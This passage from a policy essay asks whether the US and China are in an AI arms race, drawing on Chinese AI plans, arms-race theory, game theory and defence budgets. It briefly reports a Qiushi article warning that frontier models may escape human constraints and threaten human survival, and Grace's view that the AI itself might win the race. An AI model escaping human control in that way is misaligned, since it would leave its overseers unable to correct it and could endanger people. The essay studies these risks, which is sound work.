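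China's drive also began before most of the American lobbying. More than 280 million Chinese viewers watched the Google program AlphaGo beat a Korean champion at the board game Go in March 2016, and the Hudson Institute, a hawkish think tank, dates China's "AI fever" from that match. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, announced that the country should lead the world in AI by 2030. Transformer itself identifies that plan as the origin of American fears of losing. In a recorded Brookings discussion, *Are the US and China really in an AI race*, a speaker named Edelman said that people in both countries exploit race talk, Americans more so, but that it is "more baked into the dynamic in China".

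So China is openly competing in AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim holds only in its narrower form, that the Chinese government is not racing to superintelligence in the hope of dominating the world.

### What Beijing says it wants

China's main AI policy is the "AI Plus" plan, which the State Council issued in August 2025. It aims for more than 70 percent of intended users to adopt AI devices, agents and similar applications by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030. According to Transformer, the plan never mentions AGI or superintelligence. It is modelled on the 2015 "Internet Plus" plan, and its most pressing aims are to lift the economy and cope with an ageing population. The state planning commission has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, a comparison Horowitz and Scharre might also have made.

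The Jamestown Foundation (2025), an American research group that is wary of Beijing, reads the same plan very differently. It says AI Plus added "AGI-linked targets" to China's modernisation programme, after Beijing and several provinces had adopted AGI initiatives from 2020. It also argues that the party treats frontier breakthroughs and wide adoption as two halves of one strategy. Both readings can be right only if "AGI-linked" means targets that would help a country build AGI, whatever their purpose. A target for the use of AI agents in factories might do that, though it would be an odd way to begin a rush to build AGI.

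The five-year plan of March 2026 is better evidence for the hawks. It says that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer finds the wording cautious, and notes that the Chinese term for AGI can also mean AI with many uses. But ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* points out that the plan lists AGI separately from general-purpose large models, so the broader meaning does not fit here. Chinese scientists often expect AGI to need a body and experience of the physical world, so even a determined Chinese effort might put more into robots than an American one would. ChinaTalk still describes Beijing as exploring AGI for now, but says it might later decide to race.

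Official speeches mostly stress control. In July 2026 Xi told a conference in Shanghai that AI should be a symphony of global cooperation and not one country's solo performance, according to a commentary by the state news agency (新华社, *让人工智能不断增进全人类福祉、推动人类文明进步* (2026)). The commentary adds that AI should be a tool people can trust and that governments must keep it safe and controllable. This is diplomatic language, and China gives up little by using it.

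A more surprising article appeared on 16 November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, under the byline Qing Yuan. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026) warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It added that in an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and might even threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Some readers may take the article as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

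The article does not call for slowing down, and it blames unnamed countries for their export controls. A government that fears superintelligence may still seek it, just as the heads of several American laboratories have warned of the same danger for years while building ever more powerful systems. But the article does show that the idea has reached the party's senior theorists, which makes it harder to say that Beijing has not thought about superintelligence. An earlier sign was the creation of CnAISDA, a national AI safety body. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described this as a victory for Chinese experts who had long warned of catastrophic risks, though within an agenda that puts development first.

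The term "super intelligence" has also become ambiguous. Since September 2026 American officials have used it to mean AI in general, because President Trump prefers the term. When Xi visited Washington that month, the two governments set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the new term. The Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects the U.S. formulation", and kept using "artificial intelligence" in the same statement (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'*). A headline about China and "super intelligence" from late 2026 may therefore be about AI in general rather than machines more intelligent than any human.

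### What Chinese companies and the state are doing

Chinese companies speak more openly about AGI than their government does. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build it. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive gave a speech in Hangzhou under a screen that read "Roadmap to Artificial Superintelligence", and the company's shares soared, according to NBC News' *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence*. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called self-improving AI "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs, who collected the last two remarks, has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not superintelligence, which does not fit Alibaba, at least.

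These statements are evidence against the claim that China cares only about applications. They do not show a national race, because companies have their own reasons to talk this way. Alibaba has a share price to support, and critics see the same kind of motive behind American executives' speeches. Chinese laboratories also have less money and fewer advanced chips, so a strategy based on enormous computing power would suit them badly even if they wanted to pursue one. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, including its stock market flotation, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

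The Chinese state does fund AI, and in January 2025 state-backed investors set up a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan, or about $8 billion. That is a serious commitment, but it is small beside the hundreds of billions of dollars that American companies are spending on data centres, and it is meant to invest across the industry. The strongest evidence against a Chinese Manhattan Project is that, as of spring 2026, Beijing had made no concerted move to pool the country's computing power, according to Transformer. A state that meant to build superintelligence first, with fewer chips than its rival, would be unlikely to leave them scattered among competing firms.

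The evidence on secrecy is mixed. Early in 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. Beijing has since drafted export controls on models. Governments take such steps when they regard know-how as a national asset, whether for commercial reasons, military ones or both. Yet Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu have all released their leading 2026 models with open weights, so anyone, including the Pentagon, can download them. Rendall and colleagues see nothing yet like the secrecy of the nuclear arms race.

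### Whether Beijing could be hiding its aims

Hawks will answer that a government determined to build superintelligence would be unlikely to announce it. The Soviet Moon programme is a good precedent. After Apollo 11 landed in 1969, Soviet officials maintained that their country had never been in a race to the Moon, and some Western commentators believed them. Moscow did not acknowledge the programme, or the enormous rocket built for it, until 1989.

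The Chinese government's intentions are at least as hard to determine. Abiri notes that scholars have to infer them from public messages and successive versions of its rules, because its internal debates are closed. What Chinese media are allowed to publish is not a simple guide either. When a Chinese outlet covered "AI 2027", an American scenario in which the two countries race to superintelligence, it left out the race. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* considers whether the writer, the editors or the authorities were responsible, but reaches no conclusion.

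Beijing could be hiding a superintelligence programme, which is a reason to give its official speeches little weight but is not evidence that the programme exists. If both its denials and its declarations of ambition count as signs of one, nothing it says could count against the theory. The Soviet Moon programme suggests that looking for large physical infrastructure is a better test. American spy satellites photographed the Soviet Moon rocket on its launch pad while Moscow was denying that the race existed, and the data centres for a superintelligence project would also be hard to hide.

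On that test, the public evidence favours those who say China's government is not now racing to superintelligence, though less clearly than it did in 2025. That could change quickly, because the companies already have the ambition and the state could direct their chips and staff. American talk of a race might contribute to such a change. Samm Sacks, a researcher at New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its action plan in July 2025. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant there said the plan's opening line about "global dominance" made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

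If a leading Chinese laboratory stopped releasing its best work, that would be an early sign of such a change. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* sketches three futures for a Chinese model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos. In the first, the developer simply releases it. In the second, ministries and trusted companies get it first. In the third, the laboratories and the government keep it to themselves, and everyone else hears only rumours.

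## Whether military technologies produce arms races

Step 1 of the argument holds that military technologies naturally produce arms races, which implies that Beijing will soon race to superintelligence even if it is not doing so today. Scholars have examined that idea for about a century, using equations, game theory and history. Most of their work suggests that technology only partly explains arms races, and that how much each rival fears the other and what it costs each to arm matter at least as much.

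### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist, began writing equations about the causes of war while he served in an ambulance unit in the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, compares the place of his model in the study of arms races to that of supply and demand in economics. It has one equation for each country:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

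dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the levels of country A's and country B's arms, and dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which those levels change over time, t. The number k is how strongly A reacts to B's arms, and l is how strongly B reacts to A's. The numbers a and b represent fatigue, which is how much the burden of its existing arms discourages each country from adding more. The numbers g and h represent grievances, which lead a country to arm even against an unarmed rival, and are negative for a country that is content.

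Suppose that x and y are military budgets in billions of dollars, that both start at zero, and that fatigue is a = b = 0.5 and grievance is g = h = 10. If fear is k = l = 0.3, both budgets rise toward 50. At 50, fear of the rival adds 15 a year and grievance adds 10, but fatigue subtracts 25, so the budgets stay there. If k = l = 0.6, fear adds 30 at the same point, so the budgets are still growing by 15 a year. They never stop growing, because fear now rises faster than fatigue. After twenty years, each budget is about $49 billion with the lower value of k and l and $639 billion with the higher one.

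Arms settle at a steady level if ab is greater than kl and, with grievances like these, grow without limit if ab is less. In the example, ab is 0.25, while kl is 0.09 in the calm case and 0.36 in the fearful one. If B permanently adds one dollar to its budget, A eventually responds with k/a dollars, and B responds to each of those with l/b dollars. B's original dollar therefore leads it to add another 36 cents in the calm case, and the effect dies away. In the fearful case it adds another $1.44, and the increases keep growing.

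The weapons could be the same in both cases. Raising fatigue from 0.5 to 0.8 would also stop the fearful spiral, and the budgets would settle at 50 again. One calm government can also be enough to stop it. With fatigue at 0.5, if k is 0.6 but l is only 0.3, the budgets settle at about 157 for A and 114 for B. A new technology can still affect the outcome by making rivals more afraid or arms cheaper, but for step 1 to be true, military technologies would have to reliably push kl above ab in this way.

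The evidence for Richardson's equations is weaker than their fame suggests. Richardson, who said they described "what people would do if they did not stop to think", tested them on the military spending of Europe's two alliances from 1908 to 1914 and took its exponential growth as support. But spending can also grow exponentially for domestic reasons, or because both sides fear a third country. According to Smith, most surveys of later research find only limited evidence that countries follow such equations in a stable way. India and Pakistan seemed to do so from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern broke down at about the time they became nuclear powers.

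The same ambiguity affects AI. American spending on data centres has grown very fast, but much of that growth would have happened even if k were zero, because companies expect customers to pay for AI. Anyone who calls the spending an arms race has to show how much of its growth is a response to China.

Richardson's model is also hard to apply to superintelligence because its equations assume constant or declining returns, as Brito and Intriligator pointed out in a 1999 article that Smith discusses. If each advance makes the next one easier, as it would with AI that speeds up AI research, the leader's advantage grows, and the weaker side may do better to switch to a different kind of weapon than to match the leader's spending.

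### When one state's safety frightens another

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explained why states react strongly to each other's arms in some periods and hardly at all in others. Much depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage. Suppose a dollar spent on fortifications cancels two dollars spent on tanks. If A buys $100 million worth of tanks, B can restore its safety for $50 million, and any further responses will be smaller still. In Richardson's terms, k and l are low. If tanks are the better buy, B has to spend more than A did, and in a crisis both may want to attack first.

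It also matters whether governments can tell the weapons of attack from those of defence. A fort cannot invade anyone, so a country that builds forts gives its neighbours little reason to arm. A country that buys tanks instead gives them warning. Together the two conditions produce four situations:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Weapons hard to tell apart** | The most dangerous case: a state can hardly protect itself without threatening others | A mild dilemma: small responses are enough to restore safety |
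| **Weapons easy to tell apart** | Peaceful states can recognise each other, but an aggressor may still win | The safest case: states can protect themselves without threatening anyone |

AI belongs in the upper row because a model that finds flaws in software can help its owner repair their own networks or break into someone else's, and the same chips can run both jobs. Analysts disagree about which column it belongs in. Fearon guesses that AI will favour defenders on the battlefield, but Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who expect it to help attackers, for instance by making new biological weapons easier to invent. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments could disagree about which of them is ahead.

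Governments have often misjudged whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. Before 1914, most European leaders concluded from Bismarck's short, decisive wars that attackers did. They armed quickly, and once war seemed likely they were afraid to move second. In the war that followed, trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. This history is a reason for some skepticism about confident predictions of how AI will affect war.

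Jervis notes that new transport links alarm other states more if they have no commercial value. Most data centres have paying customers, so by that standard they should cause little alarm. But a data centre that serves chatbots today could train a military model next month, and outsiders would have trouble noticing.

Many diplomats have doubted that anyone can sort weapons into offensive and defensive ones, as Jervis suggests. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga said the answer depended on which end of the weapon you were looking at. Anti-aircraft missiles look defensive, but Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them. Jervis admitted that many weapons are ambiguous but argued that some, such as fixed fortifications, are not. His reply is convincing for land warfare in the 1930s but less useful for AI, which has few equivalents of fortifications.

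A security dilemma over AI could also do harm without unusual spending. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre recalls Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, asking what America should do if its rivals' fully automated weapons make decisions faster, even if the decisions are bad. Each side might remove people from more and more decisions to keep up. Neither would gain an advantage, and their wars would be harder to stop. Scharre compares this to high-speed share trading, which has contributed to sudden crashes. Regulators can halt trading when prices move too fast, but nobody has the authority to halt a war.

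### When arming makes sense

Arming can make sense even in a security dilemma, since making a dangerous neighbour less secure could deter an attack. Charles Glaser argues that the harm comes if the neighbour arms in turn, or decides that the first country is greedy and not merely afraid.

In his later work, Glaser described three situations in which a country that wants only security may do best to race: when attack has the advantage, when the country is in decline and faces a rising rival, and when its lead is in weapons that a new technology makes obsolete.

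American hawks could claim that all three apply. China has been rising for decades, and cheap drones guided by AI might make America's aircraft carriers much less useful. This is a better argument than step 1 because it explains why the United States should arm against this rival with this technology, instead of assuming that every military technology leads to a race. But like the battlefield case for racing, it supports buying drones more than training larger models.

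The weakness of Glaser's approach is that governments have to judge a rival's motives, which they often get wrong. In the 1930s Britain and France adopted a relaxed military posture, partly because they expected defence to have the advantage again. Jervis thinks both sides could have felt secure if Germany had been content with its borders, but it was not. History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?* blames the Second World War on the failure of France, Britain and the United States to outgun Germany, Italy and Japan. Someone who draws their lesson from 1914 will want restraint towards China, unlike someone who draws it from 1939.

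### Battleships, missiles, germs and computers

The naval race between Britain and Germany fits the theory well. Germany began to build a battle fleet in 1898. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship that made every older one obsolete, including Britain's own. Britain immediately lost much of its lead, and both countries hurried to build the new ships. Britain's long-standing policy of keeping a fleet as large as the next two combined closely resembled one of Richardson's equations, because it tied the size of Britain's fleet to the size of its rivals' fleets. Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, told the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis observes that the British tended to overlook Germany's own reason for fear, which was that the Royal Navy could seize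 its colonies and cut off its trade.

But the United States was building similar dreadnoughts in the same years, and the British planned their fleet against Germany, not America, because they feared Germany more. From 1912 Germany also moved money from its navy to its army, because it could not afford to outbuild Britain at sea while Russia grew stronger on land. The naval race had largely ended from fatigue before the war began.

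The nuclear race is the best evidence for step 1. The United States had more than 31,000 warheads by 1967, and the Soviet Union had about 40,000 by the mid-1980s. Yet Jervis argues that nuclear weapons should make racing unnecessary, because a country that can retaliate after any attack does not need to match every missile its rival builds.

The United States built up its missile force partly in reaction to Soviet missiles that did not exist. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, American officials and journalists warned that it would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles and leave the United States far behind. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. In 1961, satellite photographs showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful and that the United States was ahead. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Defense Secretary Robert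 McNamara said in 1967 that uncertainty about Soviet plans had led the United States to build more than it needed.

The air force, Congress and the manufacturers also wanted missiles for their own reasons. Smith cites the political scientist Dieter Senghaas, who thinks such domestic pressures explain arms races better than reactions to a rival do. If he is right, even the nuclear race was less "natural" than it looks. The warning American intelligence officials heard in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" is an uncomfortable parallel.

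In 1972, in the middle of their nuclear arms race, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up most missile defence. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each country to two sites, later one, for shooting down incoming missiles. Nuclear strategists count missile defence as offensive because it could cancel out a rival's deterrent. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

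A sceptic can reply that restraint under the ABM Treaty was easy because the defences were expensive and probably would not have worked. The Soviet Union also broke the treaty by building a radar near Krasnoyarsk, as it admitted in 1989. And in the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union each added thousands of warheads, which the treaty did not limit. So the treaty shows that enemies can agree to forgo a weapon, but mainly one that offers poor value.

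Biological weapons are a harder case for all sides of the argument. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. In 1972 both countries signed a convention banning such weapons. The Soviet Union then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but Moscow did not admit the cause until 1992.

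Hawks can fairly say that the Soviet Union used American restraint to get ahead. But there was no arms race, because only one side was competing. The United States lost little by stopping, since it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Jervis thinks the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else, and in this case the United States could be exploited without serious harm.

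The dispute over superintelligence depends on how bad it would be to come second, as did the American debate over whether to build the hydrogen bomb, then known as "the super". Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States could tolerate coming second. Its supporters said that if the Russians got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain".

Computing is the closest precedent for AI in general. Armies needed computers to break codes, design bombs and guide missiles. In the early 1960s the US government bought nearly all the integrated circuits that American firms made, mostly for missiles and the Apollo programme. By the end of the decade it bought less than half, because businesses wanted them too. The Soviet Union copied IBM's machines, while Western governments restricted what it could buy. It lost the competition, with serious military consequences. But commercial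 demand drove the growth of American computing far more than military demand did, so the competition was a technology race and not an arms race.

Step 1 is therefore false as a general law. These cases show that the same ship can start a race between one pair of countries and not another, but they are too few and too famous to show how often military technologies lead to arms races. A weaker claim still holds: rivals who already fear each other are likely to race over a weapon if they think falling behind would be disastrous and they can afford to keep up.

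### When winning is dangerous

A 1903 British army memorandum discussed building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Britain would gain an advantage if it alone built one, and would be much worse off if Russia alone did. If both built, the advantages would cancel out at considerable expense. The memorandum favoured building. Jervis, who quotes it, points out that it omitted the possibility that neither country would build.

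Game theorists put all four possibilities in a table. Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, imagined two countries that each own ten units of wealth. Building weapons costs one unit, and a country that builds alone takes everything the other has. In each cell, A's gain or loss comes first:

| Arms race | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −10, 9 |
| **A builds** | 9, −10 | −1, −1 |

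In this prisoner's dilemma, A does better by building, whether or not B builds. It gets 9 instead of 0 if B holds back, and −1 instead of −10 if B builds. B reasons the same way, so both build and each loses one unit, although both would be better off if neither built. Cooperation becomes possible if the two play repeatedly with no fixed end, because each can then punish the other for cheating.

Cooperation is easier in a stag hunt, a game that takes its name from a story by Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any of them can run off and catch a rabbit. Each would rather have a share of the stag, so a hunter leaves only if he fears that someone else will.

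Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, showed that one change turns the arms race into a stag hunt. Suppose that the countries are building powerful AI, and that if either builds it there is a 50 percent chance of a catastrophe that destroys everything both of them own:

| AI with a 50 percent risk | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| **A builds** | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

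Now A does best by copying B, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma its best choice didn't depend on what B did. If B holds back, A gets 0 by holding back too and −1 by building. If B builds, A gets −6 by building too and −10 by holding back. If catastrophe were certain, a country that built would get −11 and one that held back would get at worst −10, so neither would build.

In her 2023 Time article *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, Grace wrote that the winner of the race might be the AI itself. She compared the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by walking carefully, but someone may sprint for fear that a clumsier person will.

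Whether the game is a prisoner's dilemma depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it would be. With Grace's numbers, building alone is worth 9 − 20p, where p is the chance of catastrophe. This is positive if p is below 45 percent, so the game is still a prisoner's dilemma below that level. Many people who worry about AI think the risk is lower than that. But Grace says she made the numbers up, and human extinction is surely worse than losing ten times the cost of some weapons. If the loss from a catastrophe is 100 units instead of 10, the game stops being a prisoner's dilemma when the risk reaches about 8 percent. In a survey Grace ran in 2022, nearly half of more than 550 AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 percent or more.

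Even then, A should build if it is sure that B will, unless a second project makes catastrophe more likely. Suppose B's project alone carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, which would mean a loss of 100 units. A should not build if doing so would raise the total risk above 18 percent.

Grace also built a more detailed model, in which each side divides its effort between speed and safety, and half of each side's safety work benefits its rival. In one example, unsafe AI has only a 7 percent chance of causing doom, and the rival puts no effort into safety. The other side still does best to put all its effort into safety, even though it then has no chance of finishing first, because it gains more by making the rival's victory safer than by trying to win with an unsafe system. This result depends heavily on the rival using the safety research, which a secretive race would make less likely.

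*AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) argues that people can race even if racing is bad for them. Grace is answering the common objection that companies and governments are obviously racing. She imagines cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates because each fears that its enemies will get the treasure first, though their hurry is not evidence of whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers.

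Grace's argument applies only to AI that could destroy its owner. Software that helps an artillery unit find targets might fail and kill the wrong people, but it will not wipe out both countries, so competition over such software may still be a prisoner's dilemma. The people who decide may also have different incentives from everyone else. Grace notes that researchers and investors who want fame and money may care much more than the public about which company wins.

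A more serious difficulty is that the players may disagree about the risk. Suppose that a catastrophe means a loss of 100 units, and that Washington puts the chance at 20 percent while Beijing puts it at 5 percent. Washington would prefer to hold back if Beijing did, but Beijing thinks it is in a prisoner's dilemma and builds. Washington expects this, so it builds as well. Rendall and colleagues warn that the least cautious party may decide the outcome for everyone. That party could just as easily be Washington. The warning in *Qiushi* about AI escaping human control therefore matters more than it might seem, because a government that believes this could happen has less to gain from building superintelligence first.

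## What the two militaries spend on AI and use it for

If AI is a military technology in the strong sense, armed forces should be paying for a large share of it. If the United States and China are also in an arms race, their military spending should be growing abnormally fast. By Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, military spending normally grows by 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, but in an arms race it grows by more than 10 percent, and sometimes by as much as 20 to 25 percent. To qualify, both countries' spending must grow faster than 10 percent, and their rivalry must be the reason.

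Scharre's 2021 paper *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* applied this test to AI and found that spending was far too small to meet it. Bloomberg Government had counted $5 billion of AI research and development in the American defence budget for fiscal 2020, about 0.7 percent of the total. Private companies were spending much more, but Scharre pointed out that including their money would weaken the case for calling it an "arms" race, since most of it was not going into weapons. The American figures have grown a great deal since then, at least on paper.

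### How fast the American military budget is growing

The Trump administration asked for $1.5 trillion for national defence in fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. The Department of War's share was $1.45 trillion, 44 percent more than it had received the year before, according to its *Overview* (2026). The department wants $1.1 trillion of this through yearly appropriations and the other $350 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a spending bill by a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes.

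By early December 2026 Congress had passed neither part of the Pentagon's budget request, only a stopgap law that holds regular spending at the previous year's level until 11 December. Hadley (2026) calculated in *Congress Passes Short-Term Funding, Putting DOD's $1.5T Budget on Hold* that this leaves the Pentagon with $838.5 billion, 44 percent less than it requested.

The reconciliation money is less certain than the regular budget. In July the House adopted, by only two votes, a budget plan with room for $60 billion of the $350 billion. The Senate did not vote on a plan before the November elections. On 12 November President Trump told Republican senators to pass the whole package before Democrats take over Congress in January (Mesa, 2026, *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"*). The Senate majority leader, John Thune, would not promise that he had the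 votes (CBS News, *Thune says it's still an "open question"*).

The result of Wallace's test therefore depends on which money one counts. The table uses the department's own totals, before inflation.

| Comparison | Change | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 to 2026, all money | +17% | Enacted |
| 2025 to 2026, regular appropriations only | +1% | Enacted |
| 2026 to 2027, the whole request | +44% | Requested |
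| 2026 to 2027, the regular request plus the House's $60 billion | +15% | Not passed |
| 2026 to 2027, the regular request alone | +9% | Not passed |
| 2026 to 2027, if the stopgap lasted all year | −15% | In force to 11 December |

Nearly all of the 17 percent rise in 2026 came from one reconciliation law, which Congress passed in July 2025. The department may spread that money over several years, and almost a year later it had committed only half of it, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. Wallace's definition is based on outlays, the money actually spent. If half of the one-off money counts towards 2026, the budget grew by about 8 percent. With inflation at 3 percent, real growth was about 5 percent, which is normal by Wallace's definition.

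Appropriators in both chambers of Congress support about $1.07 trillion for 2027, close to the regular request. If Congress passes only that, growth will again be below 10 percent. Adding even the House's $60 billion would push growth above 10 percent.

The rivalry with China explains only part of the increase. The Senate committee justified its bill by citing the threat from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and the low stocks of munitions that American operations in 2026 had exposed. CSIS's *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request* cites testimony by Hegseth that the war with Iran had cost $37.5 billion by 21 July. The $350 billion package also includes about $30 billion to repair barracks, family housing and other buildings, and $870 million for school vouchers for military families.

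The department's label for spending on China, the Pacific Deterrence Initiative, covers only part of that spending. The initiative would get $11.7 billion, less than 1 percent of the request, but the submarines, bombers and long-range missiles elsewhere in the budget are also meant for a possible war over Taiwan. Another $48.7 billion would go to critical minerals, largely because the United States depends on foreign suppliers, the most important of which is China. China is clearly a major cause of the budget's growth, but no published figure separates its effect from that of Iran, Russia or barracks repairs.

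### Drones and AI in the 2027 request

The largest percentage increase in the Pentagon's 2027 budget request is for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an office that tests drones and the software that coordinates them. The Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for the office, about 240 times the $225.9 million it received in 2026 (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*).

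That figure is alarming mainly because the office was small. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems across all its branches in 2026, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems*. The closest comparable request for 2027 is $54.0 billion, four times as much. Without the reconciliation money, it is $14.8 billion, about 10 percent more than the 2026 request.

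Most of the drone money is not for AI either. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) divides the $53.6 billion that the group would get through reconciliation as follows:

- $16.9 billion to buy unmanned aircraft, boats and vehicles
- $14.4 billion to defend more than 250 sites against enemy drones
- $13.5 billion for logistics, including leased sites and thousands of containers
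- $4.5 billion for the software and control systems that let drones work together
- $4.3 billion for people, exercises and upkeep

The software line, the closest to AI, is about 8 percent of the total. An official told DefenseScoop (2026) that all of the department's planned $70 billion for drones and counter-drone systems was going into existing systems and technologies.

The department lists AI separately in its request, asking for $58.5 billion for AI and the network that connects sensors and commanders across the armed forces. That is about 4 percent of the request, compared with 0.7 percent in 2020. Of the $58.5 billion, $46.0 billion is for an "AI Arsenal" of government-owned supercomputers in protected data centres, with commercial data centres available for busy periods. In the *Overview*, the department says it needs the Arsenal "to win the AI arms race".

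Published figures for the Arsenal differ widely. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) lists $29.5 billion but doesn't explain how that relates to the $46.0 billion. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request* gives $4.2 billion. That figure comes from the procurement tables, so it appears to leave out research and running costs.

By any of these figures, the Arsenal depends entirely on reconciliation for its funding. It received nothing in 2025 or 2026, and the Pentagon normally cannot start new programmes under a stopgap funding law.

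| Billions of dollars | 2026, enacted | 2027, regular request | 2027, reconciliation request | 2027, enacted by early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group | 0.2 | 1.0 | 53.6 | Stopgap only |
| Government-owned AI computing | 0 | 0 | 46.0 | Nothing |

Congress seems willing to pay for some of the drones, but far fewer than the Pentagon wants. According to *Defense, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the bill it released in November 2026, the group would get an additional $3 billion, out of $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems. The $3 billion is about one-eighteenth of what the group was to get through reconciliation, and the bill is not yet law. The Senate Armed Services Committee also wants to withhold some of the group's money, along with some of Hegseth's travel budget, until the department delivers reports it owes Congress.

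According to Cushman's *Pentagon Budget 2026*, the reconciliation act that became law in July 2025 included $15 billion to speed up the production of low-cost weapons, and part of that was for AI.

The 2027 request for AI, excluding the AI Arsenal, is $12.5 billion, or about 1 percent of the regular defence budget. That is growth of about 14 percent a year from $5 billion in 2020, though the two figures are not quite comparable because the newer one includes command networks. Even if they were, this growth would be weak evidence of an arms race, because armed forces increase their spending quickly at first on any useful new technology. The Pentagon's spending on desktop computers, which nobody called an arms race, must also have grown by more than 10 percent a year at some point.

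### China's military budget

China's official defence budget grew by 7.2 percent in each of 2023, 2024 and 2025, and by 7.0 percent in 2026, when it reached about 1.91 trillion yuan, or roughly $275 billion. Prices in China have hardly risen in these years, so real growth has been close to 7 percent. That is faster than Wallace's normal range but well short of 10 percent.

China's official military budget grew faster before the current enthusiasm for AI. It rose by 12.2 percent in 2014 and 10.1 percent in 2015, before adjusting for inflation, and double-digit increases had been usual for two decades. Growth has since slowed along with the economy.

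China's official military budget, about $230 billion in 2024, leaves out a good deal of spending. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which tries to count military spending the same way for every country, estimated $314 billion for that year, and the Pentagon estimated between $330 billion and $450 billion. Mackenzie Eaglen of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, estimated $711 billion for 2022, partly by adjusting for the lower cost of soldiers and equipment in China.

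These estimates matter a great deal for judging whether the two militaries are comparable, another of Wallace's conditions, but less for the growth test. If China always spends 50 percent more than it admits, the true total grows at the same rate as the official one. The test would be wrong only if hidden spending were growing much faster than the rest. That is possible, particularly for military research, much of which the official budget is thought to exclude. But the Stockholm institute estimates that China's military spending rose 7.0 percent in 2024, about the same as the official budget.

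China also does not seem to have responded to the jump in American spending. Congress passed its one-off defence money in July 2025, and the following March Beijing announced a slightly smaller increase in its defence budget than the year before. This suggests a low reaction coefficient in Richardson's equations, but one year is little evidence, and a large weapons programme takes several years to show up in a budget.

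By Wallace's test, there is still no arms race, which is what Scharre found in 2021. The United States passes the 10 percent mark in 2026 if you count everything Congress approved, and it may pass it again in 2027. China does not pass it, and a surge by one side is not an arms race, although it could start one.

Wallace designed his test for fleets and armies, which cost so much that a race to build them shows up in the national accounts. A race in software might cost too little to show up there. If China spent another $10 billion a year on military AI, the growth rate of its official military budget would rise by less than 4 percentage points in the first year and not at all after that. Studies of what the Chinese military buys are therefore a useful check.

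### What the Chinese military buys

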